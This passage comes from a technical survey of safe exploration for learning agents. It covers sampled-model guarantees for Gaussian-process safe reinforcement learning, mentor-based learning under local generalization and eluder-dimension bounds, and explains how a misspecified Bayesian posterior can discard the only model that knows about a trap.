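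It starts with the probability that a random draw stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. For one coordinate, this is e^(−φ), where φ is the *small-ball exponent*, which depends on the kernel and on ζ. The true dynamics may be some distance from the mean, and a draw is less likely to land near them. The norm bound limits this reduction to a factor of e^(−B²/2). Since the d coordinates are independent, one draw is close to the truth with probability at least

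p = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)).

All M draws miss with probability at most (1−p)^M. To keep this below δ, the agent needs about ln(1/δ)/p draws.

With four state dimensions, B = 2, a small-ball exponent of 3 and δ = 0.05, p is e^(−20), and the agent needs about 1.5×10^9 draws. Raising B to 3 increases this to about 3×10^13 draws, and keeping B = 2 but doubling the dimensions to eight increases it to about 7×10^17.

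These draws only need to include, with high probability, a near neighbor of the one true function, whereas a cover of the whole class has a near neighbor for every function in it. The list of draws almost certainly omits the true function itself because, as Prajapat and colleagues point out, a function drawn from the process almost surely lies outside the class that the norm defines. The theorem still holds as long as the infinite class contains the true function.

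Covers matter here too, because the covering number of the class gives a bound on the small-ball exponent φ. This exponent rises quickly as ζ shrinks, especially when the dynamics have many inputs. For a system with six inputs (such as four state variables and two controls) and the popular squared-exponential kernel, the bound that Prajapat and colleagues use grows as the seventh power of ln(1/ζ), so reducing ζ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 128. With the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the bound grows as a power of 1/ζ itself. The number of draws grows exponentially with φ.

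### The price of a near miss

The agent does not know which draw is the close one. It therefore considers only policies whose expected cost is acceptable under every draw, and it tightens the limit from D to D − m, where

m = ζ√d · T²c/σ.

This margin comes from the argument about H and ζ. If two dynamics differ by at most ζ in each coordinate, the next states they predict are at most ζ√d apart. Both predictions have added noise with standard deviation σ, so the total variation distance between them is at most ζ√d/σ. The probability that two matched runs ever differ within T steps is at most T times that distance. If the runs do differ, their total costs differ by at most Tc, which gives the second factor of T.

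Without the noise, a small error in the predicted state could grow at every step. If the dynamics can magnify a difference between states by 10 percent per step, an error of ζ at each step can accumulate to about 138,000ζ after 100 steps. Vignola and colleagues note that their result could be extended to other kinds of noise, but the amount of data needed would then grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

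The margin m must also be smaller than Δ, or the tightened limit might rule out even the policy that was safe from the start. This gives the required tolerance:

ζ < σΔ / (√d · T²c).

ζ has to be below 5×10^(−6) for an episode of 100 steps with d = 4, σ = 0.1, c = 1 and Δ = 1. A small-ball exponent of 3 is much too low for such a small ζ. If the prior standard deviation is 1 at even one input, a draw comes within 5×10^(−6) of the mean there with probability about 4×10^(−6). The exponent is therefore at least 12.4, and with B = 2 the lemma requires more than 10^25 draws.

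### What the theorem guarantees

After every episode, the agent updates the Gaussian process and clips its draws to the new error band. The true dynamics lie inside all these bands with high probability, so clipping never moves a draw further from the true dynamics, and the draw that was already close stays close. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the tightened limit under every draw and pass through sufficiently uncertain situations. Exploration ends when no policy meets both requirements.

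With probability at least 1−2δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most D under the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues also prove that exploration ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as the best one the agent could reach by gradual changes from policies known to be safe, while keeping the expected cost slightly below D. The agent may not discover a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe region.

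The guarantee concerns expected cost, which matters a great deal if the harm is irreversible. Suppose a crash costs 100, nothing else costs anything, and the limit D is 1. A policy that crashes in 1 percent of episodes has an expected cost of 1, so it counts as safe, but it will almost certainly crash at least once in 500 episodes. To keep the total risk over those episodes below 1 percent, the designer would have to lower D to 0.002. The lower limit leaves less room for Δ, which requires a smaller ζ.

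### Thirty draws in practice

Vignola and colleagues used 30 draws in their experiments with Gaussian processes. In the four-dimensional example with p = e^(−20), the lemma guarantees only a 6×10^(−8) chance that at least one of 30 draws is close. Loosening the tolerance would not reduce the required number to 30, because with B = 2, four dimensions and δ = 0.05, the lemma requires about 8,900 draws even if φ is zero.

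The experiments used two standard simulated tasks with five random seeds each. In one, the agent swings a pendulum upright, with a cost for high angular speed. In the other, it moves a cart to swing up an attached pole, and the cost depends on how far the cart strays from the center. Applying the cost limit to all 30 sampled models kept the cost within the limit in every episode and gave nearly optimal performance, while a comparison version that applied the limit only to the mean model violated it in both tasks.

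These main runs also sampled differently from the theorem. The agent drew a new error at every step, whereas in the theorem it follows one fixed function through an episode. Sampling at every step is faster, but the theory does not cover it, because an error that changes sign from step to step tends to average out, unlike the error of a model that is always wrong in the same direction.

A separate comparison, again with 30 samples, included functions drawn once from the prior and then kept fixed, as in the theorem. These produced no violations in either task. Functions redrawn from the posterior before each episode produced none with the pendulum and small ones with the cart. For the cart, the largest average violation in a run had a mean of 0.0057 across the five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.0127, on a limit of 1.5. These numbers would result if one seed had exceeded the limit by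 about 0.03 and the other four had not exceeded it.

Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks to control a real remote-controlled race car. The car received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tires. A limit on the kinetic energy lost in collisions allowed light contact. The agent first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy, then practiced for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit throughout. The version that used only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions during training. Vignola and colleagues describe the neural-network version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

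It also did well in five simulated tasks, including one with a humanoid robot. The agent stayed within the limit in all 25 runs of each task (five initial models with five seeds each). In a test of different ensemble sizes on the cart task, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but performed slightly worse.

### Why so few can work

The experiments are good evidence that a handful of varied models is much safer than a single average one. They also suggest that the lemma's condition is far stronger than ordinary control tasks need. The lemma requires one draw to be accurate at every input. For safety, it is enough that at least one draw predicts a cost as high as the true one for the policy the agent chooses, even if that draw is quite wrong about everything else.

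If the true dynamics were drawn from the same distribution as the 30 samples, the true cost of a policy fixed in advance would be equally likely to take any rank among the 31 costs. It would therefore exceed all 30 sampled costs with probability 1/31, or about 3 percent. This reasoning does not carry over directly to the agent's own policy, which the agent chose because it looked acceptable on those 30 draws. The reasoning also requires the true dynamics to follow the designer's prior. The theorem does not require this. It covers every function within the norm bound, including very untypical ones, which is a large part of why it needs so many draws.

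The difference matters most for rare dangers. If one draw in 10,000 contains a particular trap, a list of 30 draws has about a 0.3 percent chance of including it. If no function on the list contains the trap, an agent that constrains its policy only on those functions has no reason to avoid it. Swinging up a pendulum is a poor test of this because a pendulum's dynamics are smooth.

The number of runs is also small. If no violation occurs in five independent runs, the true rate of runs with a violation could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For three runs, it could be as high as 63 percent. Vignola and colleagues call the lemma's count a conservative worst-case bound, needed for a formal guarantee over a very general class. They report that far fewer samples suffice in practice, but they do not present the experiments as a substitute for the lemma.

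In at least one experiment, a small number of sampled models met the bound. Prajapat and colleagues simulated a pendulum with one unknown function of two variables. They measured this function at 36 points spread evenly over the permitted range, then drew functions from the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.002 and a permitted failure probability of 0.1 percent, 70 draws were enough, because after the measurements each draw had about a 10 percent chance of being that close to the true function. They estimated this chance by simulation instead of deriving it from the kernel. But the measurements covered the whole region in which the pendulum was allowed to move, so most of the exploration was over before the safety guarantee began.

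In the same paper, Prajapat and colleagues simulated a car making a sharp lane change and computed the region it might reach, using 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws. More draws gave a smaller tolerance and a tighter region, which eventually fitted inside the track. An older method, which enlarges the region at each step to allow for the worst error, became extremely conservative within the first 14 of the maneuver's 51 steps. That method lets the unknown function change between steps, whereas each draw keeps the same error throughout.

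### Taking the worst case over the whole class

A proof can also avoid sampling. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) uses the same kind of norm bound and also starts from policies known to be safe. Its agent judges each policy by the highest expected cost under any dynamics inside the Gaussian process's error band. The true dynamics are in the band with high probability, so no sampled model has to come close to them and there is no ζ. The agent first explores where its uncertainty is greatest among the safe policies, which lets it certify more policies as safe, and only later pursues reward. *ACTSAFE* proves that with probability at least 1−δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

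The difficulty is finding the worst case among uncountably many functions. In the practical version for Gaussian processes, the agent simulates a finite number of random trajectories and takes the highest cost among them. The method therefore relies on a finite list again, now in the computation instead of the proof, and without a lemma for how long the list must be. On the pendulum and cart tasks, this version incurred no costs during learning, while a version that planned with the mean model was unsafe. The cautious version also earned somewhat less reward. For tasks with camera images, the agent used an ensemble of neural networks, and unsafe behavior carried no penalty during the first 200,000 steps. After that, the agent violated the constraints much less than the competing methods, though it still did so sometimes.

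Both ActSafe and the method of Vignola and colleagues limit expected cost and need a reset after each episode. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) drop the resets and prove the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the system never leaves the permitted states. This guarantee is much closer to what a robot near a stairwell needs than a limit on expected cost is.

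Their agent starts in a region where it knows how to stay safe indefinitely. It carries out a plan only if, under every plausible model of the dynamics, the plan stays within the permitted states and returns to that region. Among these plans, it looks for one that would pass through an informative state under at least one plausible model. The agent then learns something either from reaching that state or from seeing the real system deviate from the prediction. Exploration therefore ends after a finite time, with the dynamics known to a tolerance that depends on the size of the noise. The delivery robot, for example, would step towards an unfamiliar door only if it could get back to the corridor it knows under every plausible model.

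This guarantee also assumes that the noise has a known limit and that the agent can steer between any two states in its safe region. If small differences between states can grow from step to step, the errors the agent has to allow for increase exponentially with the length of the plan. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, with ten seeds each, the agent's regret was about a tenth that of two simpler methods. But checking a plan exactly against every plausible version of the dynamics is again impossible, so the implementation checks it against a finite number of samples.

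## Bounds that use similarity or dimension instead of counting models

A cover replaces an infinite class with a finite list, but the list is usually far too long for a bound that grows with N to be useful. Learning theory has other measures of how hard a class is to learn that don't require counting its members.

Suppose the robot can take a load to the basement by ramp or lift. A heavy load may tip it over on the ramp. The mentor uses the ramp for loads up to some limit and the lift for anything heavier. The limit could be any number between 0 and 100 kg, so there are uncountably many possible mentors. Yet one answer can rule out most of them, because a mentor who takes 60 kg down the ramp would also take 40 kg. The corridor with a hundred doors had only a hundred models, but the robot learned almost nothing about the other doors from an answer about one.

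### How richly a class can disagree

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a class of policies that choose between two actions is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. For a 50 kg load, some of the possible mentors use the ramp and others use the lift. For any two different loads, such as 40 and 60 kg, no mentor uses the lift for the lighter load and the ramp for the heavier one, so only three of the four combinations occur. The class of thresholds on a line therefore has VC dimension 1, even though it is infinite.

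The *Littlestone dimension* of a policy class is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on any deterministic learner. In each round, the opponent picks an input, the learner predicts the mentor's action, and the opponent announces the true action. At least one policy in the class must fit every announcement so far. With thresholds, the opponent starts at 50 kg. If the learner predicts "ramp", the opponent announces "lift", which puts the limit below 50 kg, and then picks 25 kg. The interval that contains the limit halves each time but never becomes empty, so the opponent can force a mistake at every step and the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite.

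This opponent must be very precise, because after 30 rounds the interval is only about a ten-millionth of a kilogram wide. Theorists exclude such opponents by requiring inputs to be *σ-smooth*, which means that no set of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as probable as it is under some fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. When mistakes have no lasting effect, a learner can achieve sublinear regret if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth.

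For a list of N policies, neither dimension can exceed the base-2 logarithm of N. In the corridor, both are 1, since a robot that always predicts "no stairs here" is wrong only once. But a small dimension limits only the number of mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a fatal first mistake.

### Advice that is nearly right next door

A further assumption can keep the harm from each mistake small. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that sees a state, given as a list of n numbers, at every step and either acts or asks a mentor. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step when the agent takes action a in state s. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor's answers.

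*Local generalization* means that there is a constant L such that, for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where π is the mentor's policy and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. Advice for one state is therefore nearly right in a similar one. If L is 0.01 per kilogram, a robot with a 52 kg load that follows the mentor's advice for 50 kg lowers its chance of survival by at most 0.02.

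It may seem that a stairwell violates this condition, because one more step at the edge makes the difference between safety and ruin. That depends on the mentor. Suppose the robot moves 2 cm per step and the mentor turns away 3 cm from the edge. The advice "go straight" is then right at just over 3 cm and fatal at just under 2 cm, so L has to be about 100 per meter. If the mentor turns away at half a meter, the nearest state with that advice is 48 cm from the danger, and an L of about 2 per meter is enough. A mentor who keeps a wide margin makes the assumption much easier to satisfy. (A trapdoor that looks like ordinary floor would still violate it.)

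### Asking when nothing similar has come up

The agent combines an ordinary learner with a check for familiarity. In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues break the proof into three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The first starts from a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth, it makes on the order of d ln T + 1/σ mistakes over T steps. To save the mentor's time, the agent asks for help with probability k/T at each step and shows the learner only the steps where it asked. The number of mistakes then rises to about T/k times the number the learner would make in k steps.

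The second reduction adds the familiarity check:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent searches the earlier unfamiliar states in which it asked for help and the mentor took this same action.
3. If the nearest of these is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the state with the answer.

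The search covers only states where the mentor took the proposed action, because if the learner proposes the ramp, a nearby state where the mentor chose the lift doesn't support that proposal. When the agent acts on a mistaken proposal, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within ε of the current one, so by local generalization the mistake lowers survival probability by at most Lε. The total loss is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

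With local generalization, a small dimension is useful even near a trap, because the robot can tolerate many mistakes if they are small. The algorithm still runs on a finite cover of the policy class, but only the logarithm of the cover's size affects the number of mistakes.

The familiarity check must also eventually stop prompting the agent to ask. Among the states where the agent asked although the proposal was right, any two with the same action are more than ε apart. A region of diameter D in n dimensions can hold only on the order of (D/ε)^n such points for each action, a number that grows exponentially with n.

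Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The learner then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, up to the factor d ln T + 1/σ. Each costs at most L·T^(−2/(2n+2)), so the agent's total loss of safety compared with the mentor is of order

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ).

This total covers the whole run and shrinks as the run gets longer. The designer chooses ε based on T, so an agent with a longer run is more careful from its first step.

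### From surviving to earning reward

An agent that survives may still end up somewhere worse than the mentor would have. The third reduction covers this without any change to the algorithm. Since the agent never observes μ, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every μ that satisfies local generalization. So μ can describe where the agent's actions lead, such as the probability of being upstairs at some later step, instead of survival.

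Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent's states stay statistically close to the mentor's. They split regret into a part due to worse states and a part due to worse actions in those states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret is at most T+1 times the bound on lost safety, so it grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to the same factors, which is slower than T.

The result covers MDPs with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible transitions, and it answers a question that Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open. Regret includes the lasting damage from earlier mistakes. The theorem assumes local generalization for transitions, meaning that following advice from a state at distance r changes the distribution of the next state by at most Lr in total variation.

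Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one only aims to match the mentor. But Kosoy's theorem applies only to a finite set of states, so over a long enough horizon its agent could ask about every state.

### Neither assumption is enough alone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization does not help if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. They divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is slightly risky in the middle and safe at the borders. Because both actions are safe at the borders, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so the agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another.

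Suppose there are ten million sections, L is 1, and the agent asks a million questions in a billion steps. The agent then has to guess in at least 90 percent of the sections, because it never asks about them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of only 2.5×10^(−8), but the agent makes about 450 million of them. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 80,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. As T grows, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1 for any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that falls to zero.

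A small dimension is also not enough without local generalization, as a larger version of the hundred-door corridor shows. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 inside one short interval and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor is fatal. The class of all intervals has VC dimension 2, and the inputs are uniformly random, the smoothest possible distribution. With a billion steps, a million questions and 32 million possible positions for the interval, the agent has at most about a 3 percent chance of finding it by asking. If the agent doesn't find the interval, it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake, because it will visit the interval about 30 times.

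These results do not prove that the two assumptions are necessary. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so an opponent who chooses every load can force endless mistakes, but each new mistake occurs at loads closer to the mentor's limit, where it does less harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give a separate algorithm for this case, with explicit constants. It divides the line into short segments, asks the mentor once in each, and splits a segment in two when the agent has used it often. If loads range from 0 to 1 and L is 1, the algorithm asks at most 5 million questions in a billion steps and lowers the survival probability by at most 0.004, whatever loads the opponent picks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough against such an opponent in general.

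### What the rates amount to

The factor T^(−1/(2n+2)) appears in the bounds on lost safety and on the share of steps the agent spends asking. It depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions of the state.

| Dimensions n | Factor at T = 10^9 | Horizon at which the factor is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 10^8 steps |
| 2 | 0.03 | 10^12 steps |
| 10 | 0.39 | 10^44 steps |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10^404 steps |

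Before further factors are included, the agent asks roughly 5.6 million questions in a billion steps if there is one dimension, but could ask on nine out of ten steps if there are a hundred. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of dimensions, is large.

The other factors make this worse. Even if L, d, σ and the unstated constant all equal 1, the factor d ln T + 1/σ is still about 22 at a billion steps. The bound on lost safety is then 0.12 in one dimension and 8.5 in ten, where it is vacuous. The bound on questions also contains the diameter of the visited region raised to the power n. With ten features that each range from 0 to 1, the diameter can be √10, and its tenth power is 100,000.

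Assuming smoothness can weaken a bound just as much. Suppose random disturbances spread the next state evenly over a tenth of each feature's range. With n features, 1/σ is then 10^n relative to a uniform baseline, or ten billion for ten features. If the next state is fully predictable, σ may be zero, and the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension instead.

The earlier algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell has a slightly better safety rate but asks more questions. At a billion steps, its factor for the share of questions is 0.03 in one dimension and 0.61 in ten. Irreversibility itself doesn't seem to cause the slow rates. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems in which every error is recoverable. The random questions that train the learner outnumber those prompted by unfamiliar states when the two are compared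 by their leading power of T.

An initial data set of the mentor's decisions would help because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest this as future work.

### The mentor has to be in the class

None of this requires a list of environments, and the agent does not try to predict what its actions will do. But the mentor's policy must belong to a finite-dimensional class that the agent knows, so the realizability assumption now applies to the mentor instead of the environment.

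This is an improvement because a policy is a function from states to actions, and a mentor with simple habits can work in a building that nobody could model. The dimension also grows much more slowly than the number of policies. For the network with a billion 16-bit weights, used as a class of two-action policies, the dimension is at most 16 billion. With one-dimensional states, L = 1 and the constant set to 1, the bound on lost safety falls below 1 after about 10^49 steps. That is still useless in practice, although a bound that grows with N itself would be far worse.

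The assumption is still strong. The mentor has to follow a fixed, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state. As in Kosoy's theorem, this usually excludes a person who adapts to the robot. The proof requires realizability. Without it, standard learners have regret of roughly √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too much for the last reduction to give sublinear regret.

A small mismatch can make the bound useless. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in one step out of a thousand, or a million times over a billion steps. With n = 1, ε is about 0.00003, so the bound on lost safety is 32 times L. The real harm may be far smaller, for example if the disagreements are over harmless choices, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

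### Can a good encoding make n small?

A robot's camera image may have a million pixels, yet the choice between ramp and lift might depend only on the load and the slope. If distances between states reflected only these two quantities, n would be 2. Plaut and colleagues stress that a state's numbers can be any encoding of the agent's situation. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L if it can find the distance to the nearest relevant earlier state.

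Their example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that used only size would violate local generalization, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

This is a reasonable defense of the assumption, and the encoding needs to capture less than a model of the world would. Local generalization compares two actions in the same state, so two corridors can be close in the encoding yet behave quite differently, as long as the mentor's advice for one is nearly right in the other. The counting argument also depends only on how many well-separated states the agent visits. If those states lie near a curve or a surface, the argument should work as if n were small, even if the full description is long.

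But an encoding good enough for safety has to distinguish any two states if the same advice would be safe in one and disastrous in the other. Someone who can guarantee this already knows a lot about where the dangers are. In the extreme case, the encoding could be a single number that records the mentor's correct action, which would make the problem trivial.

Designers would probably learn the encoding from data, so it would be least reliable in situations unlike that data, where the agent most needs to notice that it should ask for help. If the encoding places an open lift shaft close to an ordinary doorway, the agent treats the shaft as familiar and rolls in without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption of exact distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call building such a detector a major open problem.

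### Similarity without a mentor

An agent that cannot ask for help can only extend what it already knows to be safe. The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* knows one kind of input for which acting is beneficial, and it can abstain instead of acting for a reward of zero. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input and stops acting where the evidence shows harm.

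Relying on similarity fails if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose an agent faces T inputs, all at distance T from the familiar one. Acting might earn a reward of 1 everywhere, or a reward that falls with distance at rate L, reaching 1 − LT at these inputs. An agent that never acts loses T points in the first case, and an agent that acts even once loses at least LT − 1 points in the second, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both. Where learning is possible, the regret bound still depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

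More informative feedback can remove this exponential dependence. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study an agent that receives a noisy measurement of how close each action came to being unsafe. For example, the robot could choose a speed on the ramp and measure how close its tilt came to the angle at which it falls over. An unknown function f gives the true value for each action, and an action is safe if its value is at most zero. The agent starts with a set of actions that are safe under every function in its class.

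### The eluder dimension

Their bound uses the *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced. It measures how often a careful learner can still be unsure. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, at each new action, some pair of functions in the class differs by more than ε despite nearly agreeing on all the earlier actions taken together. It is at most N−1 for a class of N functions and of order d ln(1/ε) for linear functions of d variables.

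Suppose the robot tests the ramp with loads of 1 kg, 2 kg and so on up to 100 kg. After each safe trip, one more kilogram might still tip the robot over. This class of thresholds has an eluder dimension of 100, although its VC dimension is 1. A learner that was allowed to have accidents would find the limit in about seven trials by halving the interval, but one that approaches the limit from below may be uncertain at every step.

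*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for yes-or-no functions, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the *star number* and the Littlestone dimension are both finite. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the star number roughly as the largest number of functions that each differ from a base function at exactly one point in a chosen set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and 99 for the hundred-door corridor, where it equals the number of questions the robot needs.

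They also show that it can be exponentially large in the number of inputs for functions built from a single ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. A ReLU outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs becomes positive. It can therefore be flat almost everywhere and rise in one small region, much as a rare danger is absent from most situations and present in a few. There may be exponentially many possible locations for that region.

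### When safe actions teach nothing

Sridharan and Yoo's agent keeps every function that fits its measurements. An action is possibly safe if it is safe under at least one of these functions, and certainly safe if it is safe under all of them. An ordinary learner proposes a possibly safe action, and the agent replaces it with a certainly safe one.

Sridharan and Yoo introduce a complexity measure for this replacement. The measure is the extra loss from playing the safe action minus a multiple of the information that action provides. They measure this information by how much the remaining functions disagree about the action. If the result is zero or less, the agent learns at least in proportion to the reward it gives up, and the eluder dimension limits how much it still has to learn.

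A small eluder dimension is not enough on its own to let an agent explore when every violation is forbidden. Suppose the unknown function is linear and the only action known to be safe is to stand still. Every linear function is zero at that action, so the agent learns nothing from taking it and can never certify another action as safe. If the agent only had to keep its total violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, it could try actions that might be safe, and the eluder dimension would limit the total violations.

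Their lower bound generalizes this for a fixed loss function and a class with finite eluder dimension. If the complexity measure's average stays above zero in the long run under every replacement rule, no agent that stays safe with high probability can have sublinear regret. The proof constructs a set of safe actions that are all worse than the best safe action by a fixed amount. Even an agent that knows the exact value of f on this whole set cannot prove that any action outside it is safe.

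When small movements in every direction are safe, the agent can learn from them. For linear constraints and losses in d dimensions, where every action within distance b of standing still is safe, the regret bound over T steps is of order (d/b)·√T·ln(T/(dδ)), where δ sets the permitted chance of failure. With d = 10, b = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, the bound averages about 0.07 per step over a billion steps. The dimension multiplies this bound instead of appearing in the exponent of T.

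The result depends heavily on the linear form, which makes it possible to predict the effect of a sharp turn from that of a gentle one. For a finite set of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two functions in the class differ by at least a minimum amount on some action known to be safe at the start. No such action exists in the two-door building, because the robot cannot tell the doors apart without pushing one. The true function must also belong to the known class, so realizability is still required, but only for the safety constraint.

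Sridharan and Yoo's setting also has no state that the agent's actions can change. For example, the robot's speed on the ramp today does not affect which speeds are safe tomorrow. They leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

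## When the true environment is not in the class

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes realizability of the environment, the mentor or the safety constraint. An agent gets no automatic warning when this assumption fails. If all of a Bayesian agent's models are wrong, it still updates the models' probabilities, they still add up to 1, and after enough data one of the wrong models usually has nearly all the weight.

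### Where the posterior ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the models nearest to the truth in KL divergence as data accumulate. These are the models with the lowest average log loss. Each observation shifts the log odds between two models by the difference between their log losses, so over many observations even a tiny difference in average loss gives the better model an overwhelming advantage. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for infinite-dimensional classes.

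Berk also showed that this set can contain several models and that the posterior need not settle on any one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only two models give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6, so they are equally far from the truth. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk. An agent that deletes every model with a posterior below 10^(−4) deletes one of the two as soon as the numbers of heads and tails differ by 23. This takes about 530 tosses on average, and which model survives is due to chance.

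Sometimes the posterior doesn't concentrate on the nearest models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted polynomials to data in which a coin toss determined how each point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. Every model in the class wrongly assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The best model in the class, by both KL divergence and squared error, is the flat line y = 0. But as data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complicated polynomials, which predicted badly. The same method worked very well when the noise really was equally strong everywhere.

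This can happen because a mixture of models is not in the class, and a mixture of bad models can have a lower log loss than the best single model. To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise each likelihood to a power below 1, about 0.4 in one of their examples, so that the posterior responds more slowly to data. They leave open how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Forgetting a trap

Even when the posterior does concentrate on the nearest model, that model may be a poor guide to safety. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the KL-nearest model is often of no interest in itself, though it suits certain tasks, such as minimizing squared error in linear regression. Avoiding traps is not generally one of these tasks, because KL divergence is an average over the observations the agent actually makes, and a careful agent does not observe what happens after a fall down the stairs.

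In the earlier example with two floor plans, lunchtime traffic led the robot to delete the only plan that had the stairs in the right place. The difference between the models can be much smaller than it was there. Suppose the robot sees at every step whether anyone is in the corridor, and someone is actually there half the time, at random. Model 1 puts this probability at 42.96 percent and model 2 puts it at 42.30 percent, so they lose about 0.010 and 0.012 nats per step. The models also disagree about the door to the loading bay, which the robot has never pushed. In model 1 there is a floor behind the door, so pushing it is safe, but model 2 correctly puts a drop there that would destroy the robot.

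Each step shifts the log odds towards model 1 by 0.002 nats on average. If the models start with equal weight, the shift reaches 9.2 nats after about 4,600 steps, and model 2's posterior falls to about 10^(−4). Chance has little effect on this result, because the standard deviation of the total shift is only 0.9 nats. A robot that takes one step per second and has a deletion threshold of 10^(−4) therefore deletes model 2 about 77 minutes after it is switched on. It then assigns probability 1 to the loading bay having a floor, although none of its observations concerned the loading bay.

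More routine data only make the robot's error harder to reverse. A lower threshold delays the deletion, but not by much. The guardrail for a 1,000-bit building needed a threshold of about 10^(−303), and model 2's posterior would fall below that after about 350,000 steps, or four days. Raising the likelihoods to the power 0.4 would delay the original deletion from 4,600 steps to about 11,500.

### Why the correct model does not suffer this fate

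Now suppose model 2 is also right about the traffic, so that the class contains the truth. The cancellation from Bengio and colleagues' proof then applies, and at each step the likelihood ratio of model 1 to model 2 changes by an average factor of

0.4230 · (0.4296/0.4230) + 0.5770 · (0.5704/0.5770) = 0.4296 + 0.5704 = 1.

The ratio therefore doesn't rise on average. Its logarithm falls on average, because no model can have a lower expected log loss than the correct one. By Doob's inequality, the ratio has at most a 1 in 9,999 chance of ever reaching 9,999, the point where model 2's posterior would drop below 10^(−4).

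If somebody is really there half the time, the factors don't cancel. They average about 1.002, which compounds to about 14,000 over 4,600 steps. A tiny error about the corridor traffic is enough to turn a deletion with a chance of 1 in 10,000 into a near certainty.

Without the cancellation, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can fail too. Both consider the worst case only among models that are still plausible, and in the example the only model with a drop in the loading bay has become implausible.

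A larger class can help. The robot stops expecting the drop because its class ties each belief about the loading bay to one about the traffic. If the class also contained a copy of model 1 with a drop behind the door, this copy would predict the traffic as well as model 1 and would keep its share of the weight until somebody pushed the door. The golden-handcuffs agent relies on such copies, but they also make it avoid harmless doors.

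### When no model is left

Kosoy's algorithm can also run out of models, because the robot may observe something to which every surviving model gives probability zero. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, and Kosoy lets the algorithm do anything, such as going back to equal weights. This doesn't affect the theorem, because when the true model is on the list, the algorithm can run out of models only after deleting the true one, and the proof already counts that as a total loss. But a single unexpected observation can make the algorithm run out of models on the first day if the true model was never on the list.

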